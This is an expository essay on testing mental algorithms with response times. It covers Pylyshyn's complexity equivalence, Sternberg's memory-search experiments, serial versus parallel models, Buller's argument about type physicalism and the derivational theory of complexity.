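From two items to six, the response time grows by a factor of 625/473, or 1.32, and the number of steps by a factor of 22/14, or 1.57. The overheads account for the whole difference between these ratios, so an investigator who rejected the program because of it would be making a mistake. The 397 milliseconds make up most of every response time, which brings the ratio of any two times closer to 1. The program's ten fixed steps also bring the ratio of step counts closer to 1, but by less.

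If we compare differences instead, the overheads cancel. Response time rises by 76 milliseconds from two items to four, and by 152 from two items to six, so the larger increase is twice the smaller. The number of steps rises by 4 and by 8, which is also a ratio of 2. In general, if the time T and the number of steps S satisfy T = a + bS, then for any three inputs

(T₃ − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) = (S₃ − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁)

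as long as the first two inputs do not take the same number of steps. Subtraction removes a and division removes b. In this example T = 207 + 19S, so each step would take 19 milliseconds and the other 207 would be overhead from outside the program. Ratios of raw totals are a fair test only when neither system has an overhead, or when the investigator has measured the overheads and subtracted them.

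Pylyshyn says that a comparison needs at least one pair of inputs, because single totals from different machines can't be meaningfully compared. One pair can show that a person slows down where a program does not. But if both slow down, some choice of a and b will always turn the program's two values into the person's, so comparing how much they slow down requires at least three inputs.

He also describes the comparison as one of form, particularly of polynomial order, which is the highest power in the formula. Having the same order is a weaker condition than matching up to a linear transform. For example, n² and n² + 5n are both of order n². For n = 1, 2 and 3, n² gives 1, 4 and 9, while n² + 5n gives 6, 14 and 24. A linear transform would multiply each increase by the same factor, but here the factors are 8/3 and 2.

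### Why a single factor is a weak test

The match in the memory example is weaker evidence than it may seem. Every sloping straight line gives a ratio of 2 for those inputs, because 6 is twice as far from 2 as 4 is. A program that takes 5 + 100s steps would pass, and so would one that goes through all the items three times before answering. Any two rising straight lines are linear transforms of each other, so an investigator who varies only the number of items and finds a straight line cannot distinguish between candidates that both predict a straight line.

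Finding a straight line can still exclude candidates that predict a curve. On a straight line, the increase from two items to eight is three times the increase from two to four. A search by halving needs one more step each time the number of items doubles, so the first increase would be only twice the second. A straight line would therefore count against a search by halving, but not against any procedure that does a fixed amount of work for each item.

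Varying two properties of the input makes the test more informative. Suppose the task is to check whether two guest lists, one with n names and the other with m, have any name in common. One procedure compares every name on the first list with every name on the second, which takes n × m comparisons if there is no match. Another stores the first list in a hash table and looks up each name from the second, which takes n + m operations.

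| Names on the two lists | Comparing every pair | Storing and looking up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 and 30 | 300 | 40 |
| 30 and 10 | 300 | 40 |
| 30 and 30 | 900 | 60 |

If the first list always has ten names and only the second varies, the operation counts of both procedures grow linearly with the second list's length. The difference appears when both lists vary, because only the pairwise method does more work per added name when the first list is longer. With ten names on the first list, adding twenty names to the second adds 200 comparisons to the pairwise method and 20 operations to the table method. With thirty names on the first list, the same change adds 600 comparisons but still only 20 operations.

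Pylyshyn gives such interactions as an example of a difference that makes two algorithms non-equivalent. To detect an interaction, the investigator must use the same a and b for all inputs, because fitting a separate line for each length of the first list would hide it.

### When basic operations differ in cost

Pylyshyn's collapse rule and his linear-transform condition can conflict when a program has more than one loop. The following example uses only these two rules, though the example itself is not his.

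Suppose a program works out the postage for n parcels and m letters. For each parcel, it reads the weight, looks up the price and adds the price to the bill. For each letter, it adds a standard price. If we ignore the tests that end the loops, the program takes 3n + m steps. A second machine has a primitive operation that does all three parcel steps at once, so its program takes n + m steps. We can call these the detailed program and the compact program.

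The three parcel operations run in sequence without branching, and each uses a fixed amount of resources, so we may collapse them into one. By that rule, the programs are complexity equivalent. But four parcels and no letters take 12 steps in the detailed program and 4 in the compact one, while four letters and no parcels take 4 steps in both. The ratio between the two inputs is therefore 3 to 1 in the detailed program and 1 to 1 in the compact one. No linear transform with a positive multiplier can turn 12 and 4 into 4 and 4.

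The rules agree if only one loop varies. With no letters, the profiles are 3n and n, which differ only by a factor of 3. When both loops vary, collapsing the parcel operations reduces the count for parcels but not for letters, so no single multiplier can turn one profile into the other.

Comparing the programs by ratios therefore requires a further assumption about the relative durations of their primitive operations. If the compact program's parcel operation takes three times as long as adding the price of a letter, and the detailed program's operations all take equally long, the times match again. If the compact program's two operations also take equally long, the times do not match. The flowcharts don't show which assumption is true.

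One of Pantsar's examples shows how much can depend on the time each operation takes. The standard method for multiplying two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, takes eight multiplications and four additions when each matrix has two rows and two columns. Volker Strassen's method takes only seven multiplications, but in its original form it also takes 18 additions and subtractions, for a total of 25 operations instead of 12. It is faster only if a multiplication takes more than 14 times as long as an addition or subtraction. When programmers apply it to large matrices, they divide each matrix into four blocks and treat the blocks as the entries. Multiplying two large blocks takes much longer than adding them, so Strassen's method becomes faster.

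The need to know how long operations take relative to one another also weakens an advantage that Pylyshyn claimed for complexity equivalence. He hoped to infer the functional architecture from behaviour, so he wanted a criterion that investigators could apply without already knowing the architecture. To compare the postage programs, they would have to know at least these relative times, which are part of the architecture.

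They might estimate how long each operation takes from a different task that uses the same operations, then keep those times fixed when testing the postage program. If they instead choose the operation times that best fit the postage data, the test is much easier to pass. Any program with one loop for parcels and another for letters will then fit, as long as each parcel and each letter adds a fixed amount of time.

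Some predictions do not depend on how long each operation takes. In both postage programs, an extra parcel adds the same amount of time however many letters there are. In the guest-list task, the pairwise method predicts an interaction between the two lengths whether a comparison takes a microsecond or a second.

### Carrying out the comparison

An investigator can put these points into practice as follows.

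1. Define the task, list the primitive operations, and write out each candidate procedure using only those operations. Check that every candidate gives the right answers.
2. Choose the resource to compare, and state the relative costs of the operations with evidence from outside the experiment. If there is no such evidence, use only predictions that hold whatever the costs are.
3. Derive the number of operations for each input. Collapse unbranching series of fixed cost, but keep track of the cost of the operation that replaces them.
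4. Choose inputs on which the candidates disagree. Use at least three values of one property, and vary a second property independently of it where the task allows.
5. Measure the resource and look for one multiplier and one overhead that fit all the inputs together. Compare ratios of differences, not ratios of totals.

The table below shows some inputs that might be used for three ways of finding a name in an alphabetical list, with the number of comparisons each method makes. It assumes that each comparison shows whether the target comes before, comes after or matches the name being checked.

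| Names in list | Position of target | Scanning from the top | Scanning from the bottom | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | First | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| 15 | Last | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| 63 | First | 1 | 63 | 6 |
| 63 | Middle | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| 63 | Last | 63 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose a person finds the middle name of the longer list fastest and takes equally long to find the first and the last. With scanning in either direction, the time to find the middle name would fall between the times for the other two, however long each comparison takes. If response time increases with the number of comparisons, the investigator can reject both kinds of scanning and keep halving as a candidate.

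But the match does not prove that the person uses halving, because procedures with different intermediate states can have matching profiles, as Buller's two formulas do. Adding up a bill from the top takes as many additions as adding it up from the bottom. For prices of 5, 2 and 9, the running totals are 5, 7 and 16 from the top, and 9, 11 and 16 from the bottom. If every addition uses the same resources, the two procedures have the same profile for every bill, so comparing their profiles cannot distinguish them.

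Because complexity equivalence is necessary for strong equivalence, a mismatch can rule out a candidate. In practice, a mismatch in response times may also mean that the investigator has the wrong list of primitive operations or the wrong relative times for them, or that time does not track the number of steps. A person and a computer could run the same postage program with the same operations and still show different ratios if the person was unusually slow at reading weights.

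Suppose the investigator assumes that all operations in the detailed program take equally long, and so predicts that a parcel will add three times as much time as a letter. If a parcel adds only twice as much, the program may still be right, because its operations could differ in duration. But if each extra parcel adds more time when there are more letters, no set of fixed durations can explain the result. The investigator can then reject the program, as long as response time reflects the number and duration of the steps.

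## Testing a human case: memory search and its rival explanations

Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, studied memory search by asking people to decide whether an item was one of a few they were holding in memory. The task is useful for comparing resource profiles because people almost always answer correctly, and several simple procedures for doing it would take different amounts of time. Pylyshyn mentions it in *Constraining Functional Architecture* as an example in which psychologists assume that response times vary mainly with the number of times a person repeats a primitive operation.

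### Sternberg's two experiments

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) describes two versions of the task. In the first, participants saw a series of one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. Participants pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it had not, then tried to recall the series in order. The test digit had been in the series half the time, for every series length.

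Eight students each completed 144 test trials. They pulled the wrong lever on 1.3% of these and recalled the series imperfectly on 1.4%, so they nearly always had the right digits in memory. A fitted line, 397.2 + 37.9s milliseconds for a series of s digits, accounted for 99.4% of the variation in their mean response times.

In a longer series, each digit was also less likely to be the test digit. The digit in a one-digit series was tested on half the trials, but each digit in a six-digit series was tested on only one trial in twelve. People might therefore have responded more slowly to longer series because they expected each digit less. In the second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for a long run of trials, and Sternberg drew the test digits from a pool with the same mix of common and rare digits for every set size. The slope was almost unchanged,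 at 38.3 milliseconds per digit. Practice had not made the search faster either, although participants had already used the set on an average of 120 trials.

This control was incomplete, because a digit that formed a set by itself still came up four times as often as each digit in a set of four. Expectation could have sped up "yes" responses to small sets, but it cannot explain why "no" responses also slowed down as the set grew.

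### Why Sternberg concluded that the search runs to the end

Sternberg proposed that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. If each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, response time rises in a straight line with the number of remembered digits, and the other 397 milliseconds are overhead, such as perceiving the test digit and pulling the lever. At this speed people compare about 26 digits per second, roughly four times as fast as they can silently say them, so they cannot be searching by reciting the list to themselves.

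A serial search, which makes one comparison at a time, can stop in two ways. A self-terminating search stops as soon as it finds a match. An exhaustive search goes through every digit even after a match. On "no" trials both need s comparisons, because only a complete search can establish that the test digit is absent. On "yes" trials the match is equally likely to be in any position, so a self-terminating search needs

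(1 + 2 + … + s) / s = (s + 1) / 2

comparisons on average.

| Digits in memory | Exhaustive, "yes" or "no" | Self-terminating, "no" | Self-terminating, "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |

If the search is self-terminating, the line for "yes" responses should rise half as steeply as the line for "no" responses. An average slope of 37.9 milliseconds would then come from slopes of about 25 and 51. In the first experiment the two slopes differed by 9.6 milliseconds, mainly because "yes" responses were unusually fast when there was only one digit. This made the "yes" line steeper, whereas a self-terminating search would make it shallower. For two to six digits, the slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. In the second experiment they differed by 1.6 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded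 that the search was exhaustive.

Finishing the list can be faster than stopping at a match if checking whether there has been a match is slow and people can't check and compare at the same time. Sternberg suggested that both might be true. Suppose a check takes 100 milliseconds. Six comparisons at 38 milliseconds each, followed by one check, take 328 milliseconds. A search that checks after every comparison, and stops after 3.5 comparisons on average, takes 483 milliseconds.

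### Isolating the stages

The slope reflects only the time taken by the comparisons, while the 397 milliseconds combine several other processes. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders introduced a way to time such processes separately. He compared tasks that differed by a single mental process and took the difference between their response times as its duration. For example, people might press a key whenever a light comes on, and in another task press it only if the light is red. The second task takes longer because they have to identify the colour. The difference equals the time needed to identify the colour only if everything else stays the same. It would be misleading if people also prepared their finger movement less fully when they might not have to press.

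In Sternberg's additive-factors method, published in 1969, the investigator changes two features of the task, each intended to lengthen a different stage, and tests whether their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. The method does not require adding or removing a whole process. The invented figures below are for a version of the memory experiment in which the test digit is sometimes blurred.

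| Test digit | Two digits in memory (ms) | Six digits in memory (ms) | Increase (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 473 | 625 | 152 |
| Blurred, if this adds 60 ms to reading the digit | 533 | 685 | 152 |
| Blurred, if this adds 10 ms to each comparison | 493 | 685 | 192 |

If blurring affects only the initial reading of the digit, it adds 60 milliseconds however many digits are in memory. If it slows each comparison, the added time grows with the number of comparisons. An investigator who tested only with six digits in memory would see 685 milliseconds in both cases and could not tell which stage had slowed down.

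In Sternberg's method, additive effects are evidence that two changes to a task affect separate stages, and an interaction is evidence that they affect the same stage. According to Townsend's *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), the original method assumed that the stages followed one another. Additive results could therefore support a serial arrangement, but the method had no interpretation for interactions produced by other arrangements. A small experiment may also fail to detect a real interaction.

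Attention is a second resource to measure. In a dual-task experiment, people search their memory while doing something else, such as pressing a pedal when they hear a tone. If searching six digits takes more attention than searching two, their responses to the tone should be worse when they search six. This can reveal a demand on attention that search time does not show, but a slow response to the tone could mean either that the tasks are drawing on the same limited capacity at the same time or that one is delayed until the other finishes.

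In a related check, Sternberg gave people extra items to remember that had no bearing on the lever response. The relation between response time and the number of relevant digits did not change, so the slope seems to reflect searching for the digits and not just the effort of remembering them.

### How a parallel search can produce the same times

People might instead make all the comparisons at once and respond when the last one finishes. If every comparison took the same time, this parallel search would be as fast for six digits as for one, but response times rise with the number of digits. If the durations vary, though, the slowest of six comparisons will usually take longer than the slowest of two.

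We can work out how much longer if we assume that a comparison is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond no matter how long it has been running. Its duration then has an exponential distribution. If it finishes at rate v, its mean duration is 1/v, and the probability that it is still running after time t is e^(−vt).

Suppose n comparisons run independently, each at rate v. They have a combined rate of nv, so the first one finishes after 1/(nv) on average. The next takes a further 1/((n − 1)v), because n − 1 comparisons are still running, and so on. The mean time until all of them have finished is

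(1/v)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

The second digit adds 1/2 to the sum, while the sixth adds only 1/6, so the predicted times follow a flattening curve. Sternberg's mean response times departed significantly from such a curve. He also used an upper limit on how fast response times can rise in any parallel search whose comparison times are independent, whether or not they are exponential. The observed times for "no" responses rose faster than this limit.

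This argument is sound, but Townsend points out that it rules out only parallel searches with unlimited capacity, in which the average time for one comparison doesn't depend on how many others are running. If the comparisons share a limited capacity, each one slows down when there are more of them.

To see how a shared capacity can produce a straight line, suppose the total rate is always v. While k comparisons remain unfinished, each receives an equal share and finishes at rate v/k. The probability that a particular one is still running after time t is e^(−vt/k), and the probability that all k are still running is

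(e^(−vt/k))^k = e^(−vt).

This is also the probability that a single comparison at the full rate v is still running after time t, so the wait for the next completion has the same distribution as one step of a serial search. When a comparison finishes, the others take over its share of the capacity. Because durations are exponential, the time the others have already spent does not change the distribution of their remaining time, and the calculation applies again with k − 1 comparisons. Both searches consist of n such waits and take n/v on average.

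| Digits compared | Serial (ms) | Parallel, fixed total capacity (ms) | Parallel, unlimited capacity (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

More data of the same kind will not distinguish the serial search from the parallel search with fixed total capacity, because both produce the same distribution of times. Changing the stopping rule does not help either. If both searches stop at a match, the matching digit is equally likely to finish in any position, so both take (n + 1)/2 waits on average. Even a dual-task measure could fail, because a serial search that devotes its full capacity to each comparison uses the same amount of capacity for the same length of time as the parallel search.

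Yet the searches go through different intermediate states. A serial search has at most one comparison in progress at any moment, while the parallel search may have several. The searches are therefore not strongly equivalent by Buller's standard, which requires intermediate states to correspond one to one.

Within a few years of Sternberg's paper, psychologists proposed parallel models that imitate serial ones, and by 1977 Townsend and Dirk Vorberg had proved equivalences between wide classes of them. Townsend therefore interprets a rising line mainly as evidence of limited capacity. He thinks a flat line can be much better evidence, because under suitable conditions it strongly suggests parallel processing. A serial search could keep response time constant only by speeding up each comparison in proportion to the number of items, which is seldom plausible.

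Some researchers knew about the problem but still preferred the serial account because they thought it was simpler. Townsend was unconvinced. Practice makes the line much flatter in some tasks, and he thought it simpler to suppose that a parallel process gains capacity than that a serial process becomes parallel.

### Anderson's claim that behaviour cannot decide

When John Anderson published *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), psychologists were arguing about whether people store mental images in a form resembling pictures or sentences. He made the more general claim that behaviour alone cannot settle such a question. A theory has to specify both how people represent information and what processes they apply to it, and a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

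One theory of Sternberg's task might suppose that a person stores 3, 7 and 1 as a sequence and compares the test digit with each item. Another might suppose that the person has ten mental boxes, labelled 0 to 9, and stores each digit's place in the series in the box with that digit's label. Box 3 would contain "first", box 7 "second" and box 1 "third", and the others would be empty. Both representations contain the same information, including the order.

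The obvious way to use the boxes is to look in the one labelled with the test digit, which would take the same time for every series. But a theorist could propose that people look through all ten boxes and spend an extra 38 milliseconds on each full one. The two theories would then predict the same answers and the same straight line.

In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn replies that psychology is no worse off here than other sciences. An unlimited number of theories fit any finite set of observations, and with enough changes to the laws of physics we could even maintain that the earth is flat. Scientists reject such theories because they look for general laws that predict new observations. They do not accept a theory with as many adjustable quantities as data points, or one that needs revision after each new result.

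Pylyshyn also relies on his distinction between the answers a model must produce and the response times that indicate how a person produced them. He compares this with linguistics, where a grammar has to generate the sentences of a language but not speakers' judgements about them, such as the judgement that a sentence is ambiguous. Linguists use these judgements to work out the structure of the sentences. By treating the two kinds of utterance differently, they can learn more than they could from a list of everything people say.

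The computer scientist Hayes-Roth attacked Anderson's argument more directly in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978). He argued that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions, and he listed five fallacies in the reasoning. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

Pylyshyn's reply is effective against the ten boxes, because the theorist who proposed them chose the extra 38 milliseconds to fit the data and would have to give an independent reason for it. It is much less effective against the parallel search with shared capacity, which is as simple as the serial model and assumes a limit on mental capacity that is plausible for other reasons. Separating answers from response times does not help here because the two searches produce the same answers and the same times, so an investigator needs a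 different experiment.

### Experiments that can separate serial from parallel search

Pylyshyn had cited an earlier paper by Townsend, alongside Anderson's, for the view that behaviour does not determine which theory of mental processing is correct. But by 1990 Townsend was arguing that researchers could and should distinguish serial from parallel processing. The usual experiment had failed to do this because it varied the number of items, which mainly tests capacity.

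One alternative is to show people a display that contains either only targets or no targets, and let them answer "yes" as soon as they identify one. A serial search should take the same time however many targets there are, because the first item it examines is always a target. In an unlimited-capacity parallel search, more targets give more chances to finish early, so responses should become faster. Townsend judged that the results of such experiments mostly favoured parallel processing.

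However, this test also fails to distinguish the search with fixed total capacity from the serial search. With n targets, each comparison has rate v/n, so the first one finishes at the combined rate v regardless of n. Both models therefore predict constant times. Faster responses with more targets would be evidence against both models, while constant times would be consistent with either.

Another experiment shows people five items, either all together for 200 milliseconds or one at a time for 200 milliseconds each. A serial process has only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so it should make more mistakes in that condition. A parallel process with unlimited capacity has 200 milliseconds for every item in both conditions, so it should be equally accurate in both. Experiments of this kind also supported parallel processing. Lower accuracy when the items appeared together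 would have been weaker evidence for a serial process, because a parallel process that divides a fixed capacity among five items could produce the same result.

More directly, experimenters can look for the intermediate states that distinguish the two processes. Interrupting a serial process should leave at most one item partly processed, while interrupting a parallel process may leave several. If people process letters in parallel and have taken in only part of each, they might mistake several for similar letters on the same trial. A serial process should produce at most one such mistake, apart from guesses. Experimenters can also ask for a second answer about each item and see how often it is right when the first was wrong. In a pilot experiment that Townsend describes, the second answers were compatible with the least restrictive serial model but hard to reconcile with stricter ones.

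These tests require items with parts that people can process separately. They cannot distinguish a parallel process from one that works on a single item at a time but keeps switching items before finishing them. A person's second answer may also depend more on their first answer than on what they saw.

### Systems factorial technology

Townsend and his colleagues extended the additive-factors method to arrangements other than serial stages. Their approach, now called systems factorial technology, keeps the number of items fixed and varies how quickly people can process each one. For memory search, an experimenter could use two remembered items and vary how easily people can tell each one from the test item. On "no" trials, people have to complete both comparisons, so the search can't stop after the first.

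Suppose an easy comparison takes 30 milliseconds and a hard one 50, and ignore random variation.

| Comparisons | Serial (ms) | Parallel, separate capacities (ms) | Parallel, shared capacity (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the first hard | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Only the second hard | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Both easy | 60 | 30 | 60 |

The investigator calculates an interaction contrast:

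(both hard − only the first hard) − (only the second hard − both easy).

For the serial search, this is (100 − 80) − (80 − 60) = 0, because making the second comparison harder adds 20 milliseconds whether the first is easy or hard. For the parallel search with separate capacities, it is (50 − 50) − (50 − 30) = −20, because making the second comparison harder adds no delay if the first is already hard, since both finish together.

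Researchers can get more from the same data by applying the contrast to whole distributions of response times. For each of the four conditions, they calculate the proportion of responses not yet made at each moment, then combine the four proportions in the same way as the four times above. A serial search that completes both comparisons gives a curve that is negative at first and positive later, with equal areas below and above zero. The corresponding parallel search with separate capacities gives a curve that is never positive. These predictions do not require exponential durations or any other particular distribution.

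They do require selective influence, which means that each change affects only the processing of its own item. Without it, two comparisons that share a fixed capacity give the same total times as a serial search, as the last column of the table shows. If one is easy and the other hard, both run at half speed until the easy one finishes after 60 milliseconds. The hard one then needs 20 more milliseconds at full speed and finishes after 80. If both are hard, both finish after 100. Making the easy comparison hard therefore delays the other one from 80 to 100 milliseconds, which violates selective influence.

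A contrast of zero, or the matching S-shaped curve, therefore excludes the shared-capacity search only if there is reason to think that the comparisons do not affect each other. A clearly negative contrast is stronger evidence because it is incompatible with both the serial search and this parallel one. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, describe serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart". They say that investigators have to consider capacity, the stopping rule and dependence between items together, and that researchers have often confused these properties with whether the search is serial or parallel.

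When psychologists applied these methods to Sternberg's task, they found strong evidence of purely serial search in some cases and purely parallel search in others, varying with the individual and the time between stimuli. Sternberg could not have detected such a mixture from his average over eight people, although his analysis did suggest that the slope varied between participants.

Defenders of serial exhaustive search reply that some critics used modified procedures, which produce response times that look similar but differ in their exact values. If so, evidence of parallel search in a modified task does not refute Sternberg's account of the original one. Townsend thought that even a well-designed test could guarantee an answer only for the particular experiment, since small changes in an experiment can change the processes people use.

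## Justifying the step from time to procedure

Sternberg and his critics disagreed about how people search their memory, but they all assumed that response times reflect the steps of the search. This is a linking assumption, a claim that connects something we can measure with a property of the algorithm. If it is false, even precise measurements can lead us to infer the wrong procedure.

### Why an algorithm has no duration

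Searching 1,000 names by halving needs at most ten comparisons, whether a clerk or a laptop does it. The clerk may take a minute and the laptop a few microseconds. Those times describe particular searches, and the algorithm itself has no duration.

Pylyshyn applies this to thought in *Constraining Functional Architecture*. He distinguishes a type of mental event, such as thinking that 2 + 3 = 5, from its tokens, the particular occasions on which someone thinks it. Each token is also an event in a brain, with a temperature, a volume and a duration. We would not expect all these brain events to have the same temperature or volume, and Pylyshyn says we cannot assume in advance that they have the same duration. He finds it plausible that some elementary operations always take about the same time, but psychologists would have to discover this about the brain before they could rely on it.

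His example of times that differ while the procedure stays the same is a computer that keeps its records on a disk. To read a record, the machine moves an arm across the disk, and the delay depends on how far the arm has to travel. Suppose a search takes 5 milliseconds when the arm starts near the right record and 20 when it starts at the far edge. The program makes the same comparisons in the same order both times, so the extra 15 milliseconds are not evidence about its algorithm.

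Averaging over many runs removes delays that vary at random, but not those that always affect the same inputs. If the records for names from N to Z lie on a distant part of the disk, every search for one of them will be slow. An observer who measures only time could easily conclude that the program takes more steps to find those names.

Pylyshyn therefore treats response time as a fallible index of processing, much as psychologists treat changes in the skin's electrical conductance. Researchers who rely on it need independent evidence that it rises with the number of steps. Such evidence can come from checking whether other methods lead to the same conclusions. He expects the index to be less reliable for reasoning than for perception or the control of movement, because reasoning depends less closely on particular brain structures.

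Long times can also be a warning. People can imitate other machines step by step, so an experiment might measure the imitated machine instead of the person's own basic operations. Pylyshyn assumes this is not happening when each operation takes about 20 to 100 milliseconds, a range that includes Sternberg's 38 milliseconds. He is more cautious about longer times. In the lexical decision task, for example, people say whether a string of letters is a word. This takes considerably longer than reading a word, so researchers began to suspect that it includes an extra decision, such as double-checking. Anything that speeds up responses might then be affecting the checking and not the search for the word in memory.

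### Buller's argument

Buller argued in 1993 that response times cannot favour one theory of a mental procedure over another unless types of computational state correspond to types of brain state. He considers theories that reproduce all of a person's answers, including the mistakes, so only evidence about the intermediate steps can distinguish them. Psychologists compare the number of steps in a theory with the time a person takes, because they cannot count the person's steps directly and a procedure has no speed until a physical system carries it out. They therefore need a reason to think that more steps mean more time.

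Suppose people take longer to solve problem A than problem B, and two theories disagree about which problem needs more steps.

| Theory | Steps for A | Steps for B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Theory 2 | 10 | 20 |

The result seems to support Theory 1. But a defender of Theory 2 can reply that the brain carries out the steps for B faster. This reply is possible if token physicalism is true. On that view, every computational state is a brain state, but occurrences of the same type of computational state may be different types of brain state. One might be an event inside a neuron, another the firing of a neuron, and another the activity of a whole group of neurons. These can take very different amounts of time.

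We could try to block the reply by counting only the firing of a neuron as a step. Buller objects that, if token physicalism is true, no study of the brain could justify that choice. It would not solve the problem anyway, because firing time depends on the type of neuron. He gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds, citing the philosopher Patricia Churchland. If the ten steps for A take 0.5 milliseconds each and the twenty for B take 0.2 each, then A takes 5 milliseconds and B takes 4, which still fits Theory 2.

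One might object that if A takes longer on every trial and for every participant, it would be a strange coincidence for faster neurons always to have worked on B. Buller agrees, but he asks what entitles us to call it a coincidence, since we do so because we assume that such a regular result must have a cause. Token physicalism gives no reason to expect a computation to take the same time whenever it occurs. Buller concludes that anyone who relies on the regularity must accept type physicalism, the view that each type of computational state corresponds to one type of brain state.

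If type physicalism is true, timing can favour one theory over another when they disagree about which of two problems involves all the steps of the other and more. Suppose that, according to Theory 1, solving problem A involves all ten steps for problem B and ten others. The ten shared steps are then the same types of brain process in both problems, so A should take longer. If, according to Theory 2, the steps for A are only part of those for B, then B should take longer.

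If the problems instead have no steps in common, the ten steps for A could all be slow types of brain process and the twenty for B fast ones, even if type physicalism is true. Buller therefore also requires each theory to specify which type of brain state corresponds to each type of computational state, so that researchers can use known neural speeds to estimate the times in advance. A theorist could still revise these assignments after seeing the data. But needing to revise them would count against the theory, and the new assignments would have to obey neurological laws about which brain states can follow which.

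Buller concludes that psychologists cannot identify mental procedures without studying the brain at the same time. He also argues that only type physicalism can make sense of psychologists' practice of using timing to test theories, so the practice is some evidence for type physicalism.

### Would stable durations be enough?

The argument shows that something must connect steps with times, but that connection need not be a correspondence between types of state. A computer could have two processors made of different materials, run both from the same clock, and move programs between them without warning. An addition would be a different type of physical event on each processor, but it would always take one tick. An observer could use timing to compare theories about a program on this computer without knowing that it had two processors.

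Durations might also vary even when types correspond. If we classify brain states by the kind of neuron involved, for example, a state of the same type could last longer when a person is tired. Timing evidence requires at least relative durations to be stable, and this requirement is closer to what Pylyshyn asked for.

Buller could reply that, without type physicalism, we have no reason to expect stability. But token physicalism allows other reasons for it, as the computer's clock shows. Investigators can also test for stability by estimating how long an operation takes in one task and using the estimate to predict times in another. Sternberg's two experiments used different procedures but gave almost the same slope. This is good evidence that each extra digit adds a stable amount of time, though we cannot learn from it what happens during that time.

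It may even be enough for durations to be stable within each person. The comparison between A and B takes place within each person, so if one person after another takes longer to solve A, we can generalise from those results even if their brains carry out the steps in different ways. Buller therefore seems too strict when he says that, if computational types correspond to brain types only within an individual, timing could test theories about that individual but not about human cognition in general. Investigators should still analyse each person separately, because two people could use the same procedure but differ in which operations they find slow.

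Buller's worry about problems with no shared steps remains. The postage programs showed that knowing durations are stable does not help if we don't know what the durations are. The worry is less serious in Sternberg's task, where remembering six digits instead of two adds more comparisons of the same kind. But even when one problem includes all the steps of another, the extra steps need not add time if they can happen at the same time as the rest.

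### The derivational theory of complexity

Psycholinguists faced this possibility when they tried to test a grammar by timing. In the 1960s, transformational grammar assigned each sentence a deep structure and a surface structure, and rules called transformations converted the first into the second. For example, "Mary called up the doctor" and "Mary called the doctor up" have the same deep structure, but a transformation moves "up" to the end in the second.

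Noam Chomsky and George Miller proposed in 1963 that people's performance might depend on the number of transformations in a sentence, an idea that became known as the derivational theory of complexity. Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, set out its assumptions. The theory assumes that listeners recover both the surface structure and the deep structure of a sentence, and that they get from the first to the second by undoing the transformations. It also assumes that each grammatical operation corresponds to one mental action, that each action takes one unit of time, and that the actions happen one after another. If two sentences are otherwise alike, the one with more transformations should therefore take longer to process.

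Psycholinguists ran many experiments in the 1960s, and processing times did not follow the number of transformations, although the theory required them to. Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett reviewed this work in 1974 and concluded that listeners use the structures in the grammar but do not recover them by carrying out its transformations.

The prediction combined a grammar with two linking assumptions, that mental actions correspond to grammatical rules and that they happen one at a time. Its failure showed that at least one of the three was wrong. The linguist Joan Bresnan wrote in 1978 that many psychologists blamed the grammar, and that some had given up on including any grammar in a model of language use. She proposed a grammar without transformations, which left listeners with less to compute.

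Berwick and Weinberg showed that relaxing the assumption of serial processing could also explain the results. They kept the transformations and a close correspondence between grammatical rules and mental actions, but allowed some actions to happen at the same time. For example, suppose a sentence requires four operations of 50 milliseconds each. They take 200 milliseconds one after another but only 50 if they all happen together, the same as a sentence with one operation. Their own proposal built on Parsifal, Mitchell Marcus's program for analysing sentences.

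This reply would be too easy if a theorist could choose any machine that fit the measured times. Berwick and Weinberg argue that parallel processing is reasonable for language, and they require similar support from anyone who uses timing to choose a grammar. That person must describe the machine that runs the grammar, including how long each primitive operation takes, and give independent reasons for the description. Nobody had done this, so they judged the existing evidence neutral between the grammars. Their requirement resembles Buller's, but it allows an abstract description of the machine that doesn't identify types of brain state.

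The assumed correspondence between rules and actions can also be stricter or looser. In the strictest version, four transformations require four mental actions. A looser version requires only that longer derivations take more actions, so five grammatical steps might become seven or eight mental ones. This still predicts which sentences are harder. But if listeners only have to arrive at the same structures by any means, we can't derive a timing prediction from the grammar. Chomsky warned in 1968 against treating the order of grammatical rules as the order of a listener's mental actions.

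Linguists still disagree about how a derivation, the sequence of steps by which a grammar builds a sentence, relates to the mind. Phillips and Lewis (2013), in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, point out that many grammars start with the most deeply embedded words, which often come near the end, while speakers and listeners start at the beginning. They distinguish three interpretations of such a grammar. A literalist thinks people can carry out the steps in the grammar's order, even if they do not normally do so in conversation. A formalist treats the steps as formal relations among structures and makes no claim about their order in time. An extensionalist claims only that the grammar generates the right set of sentences. This is a claim about weak equivalence, so processing times are irrelevant to it.

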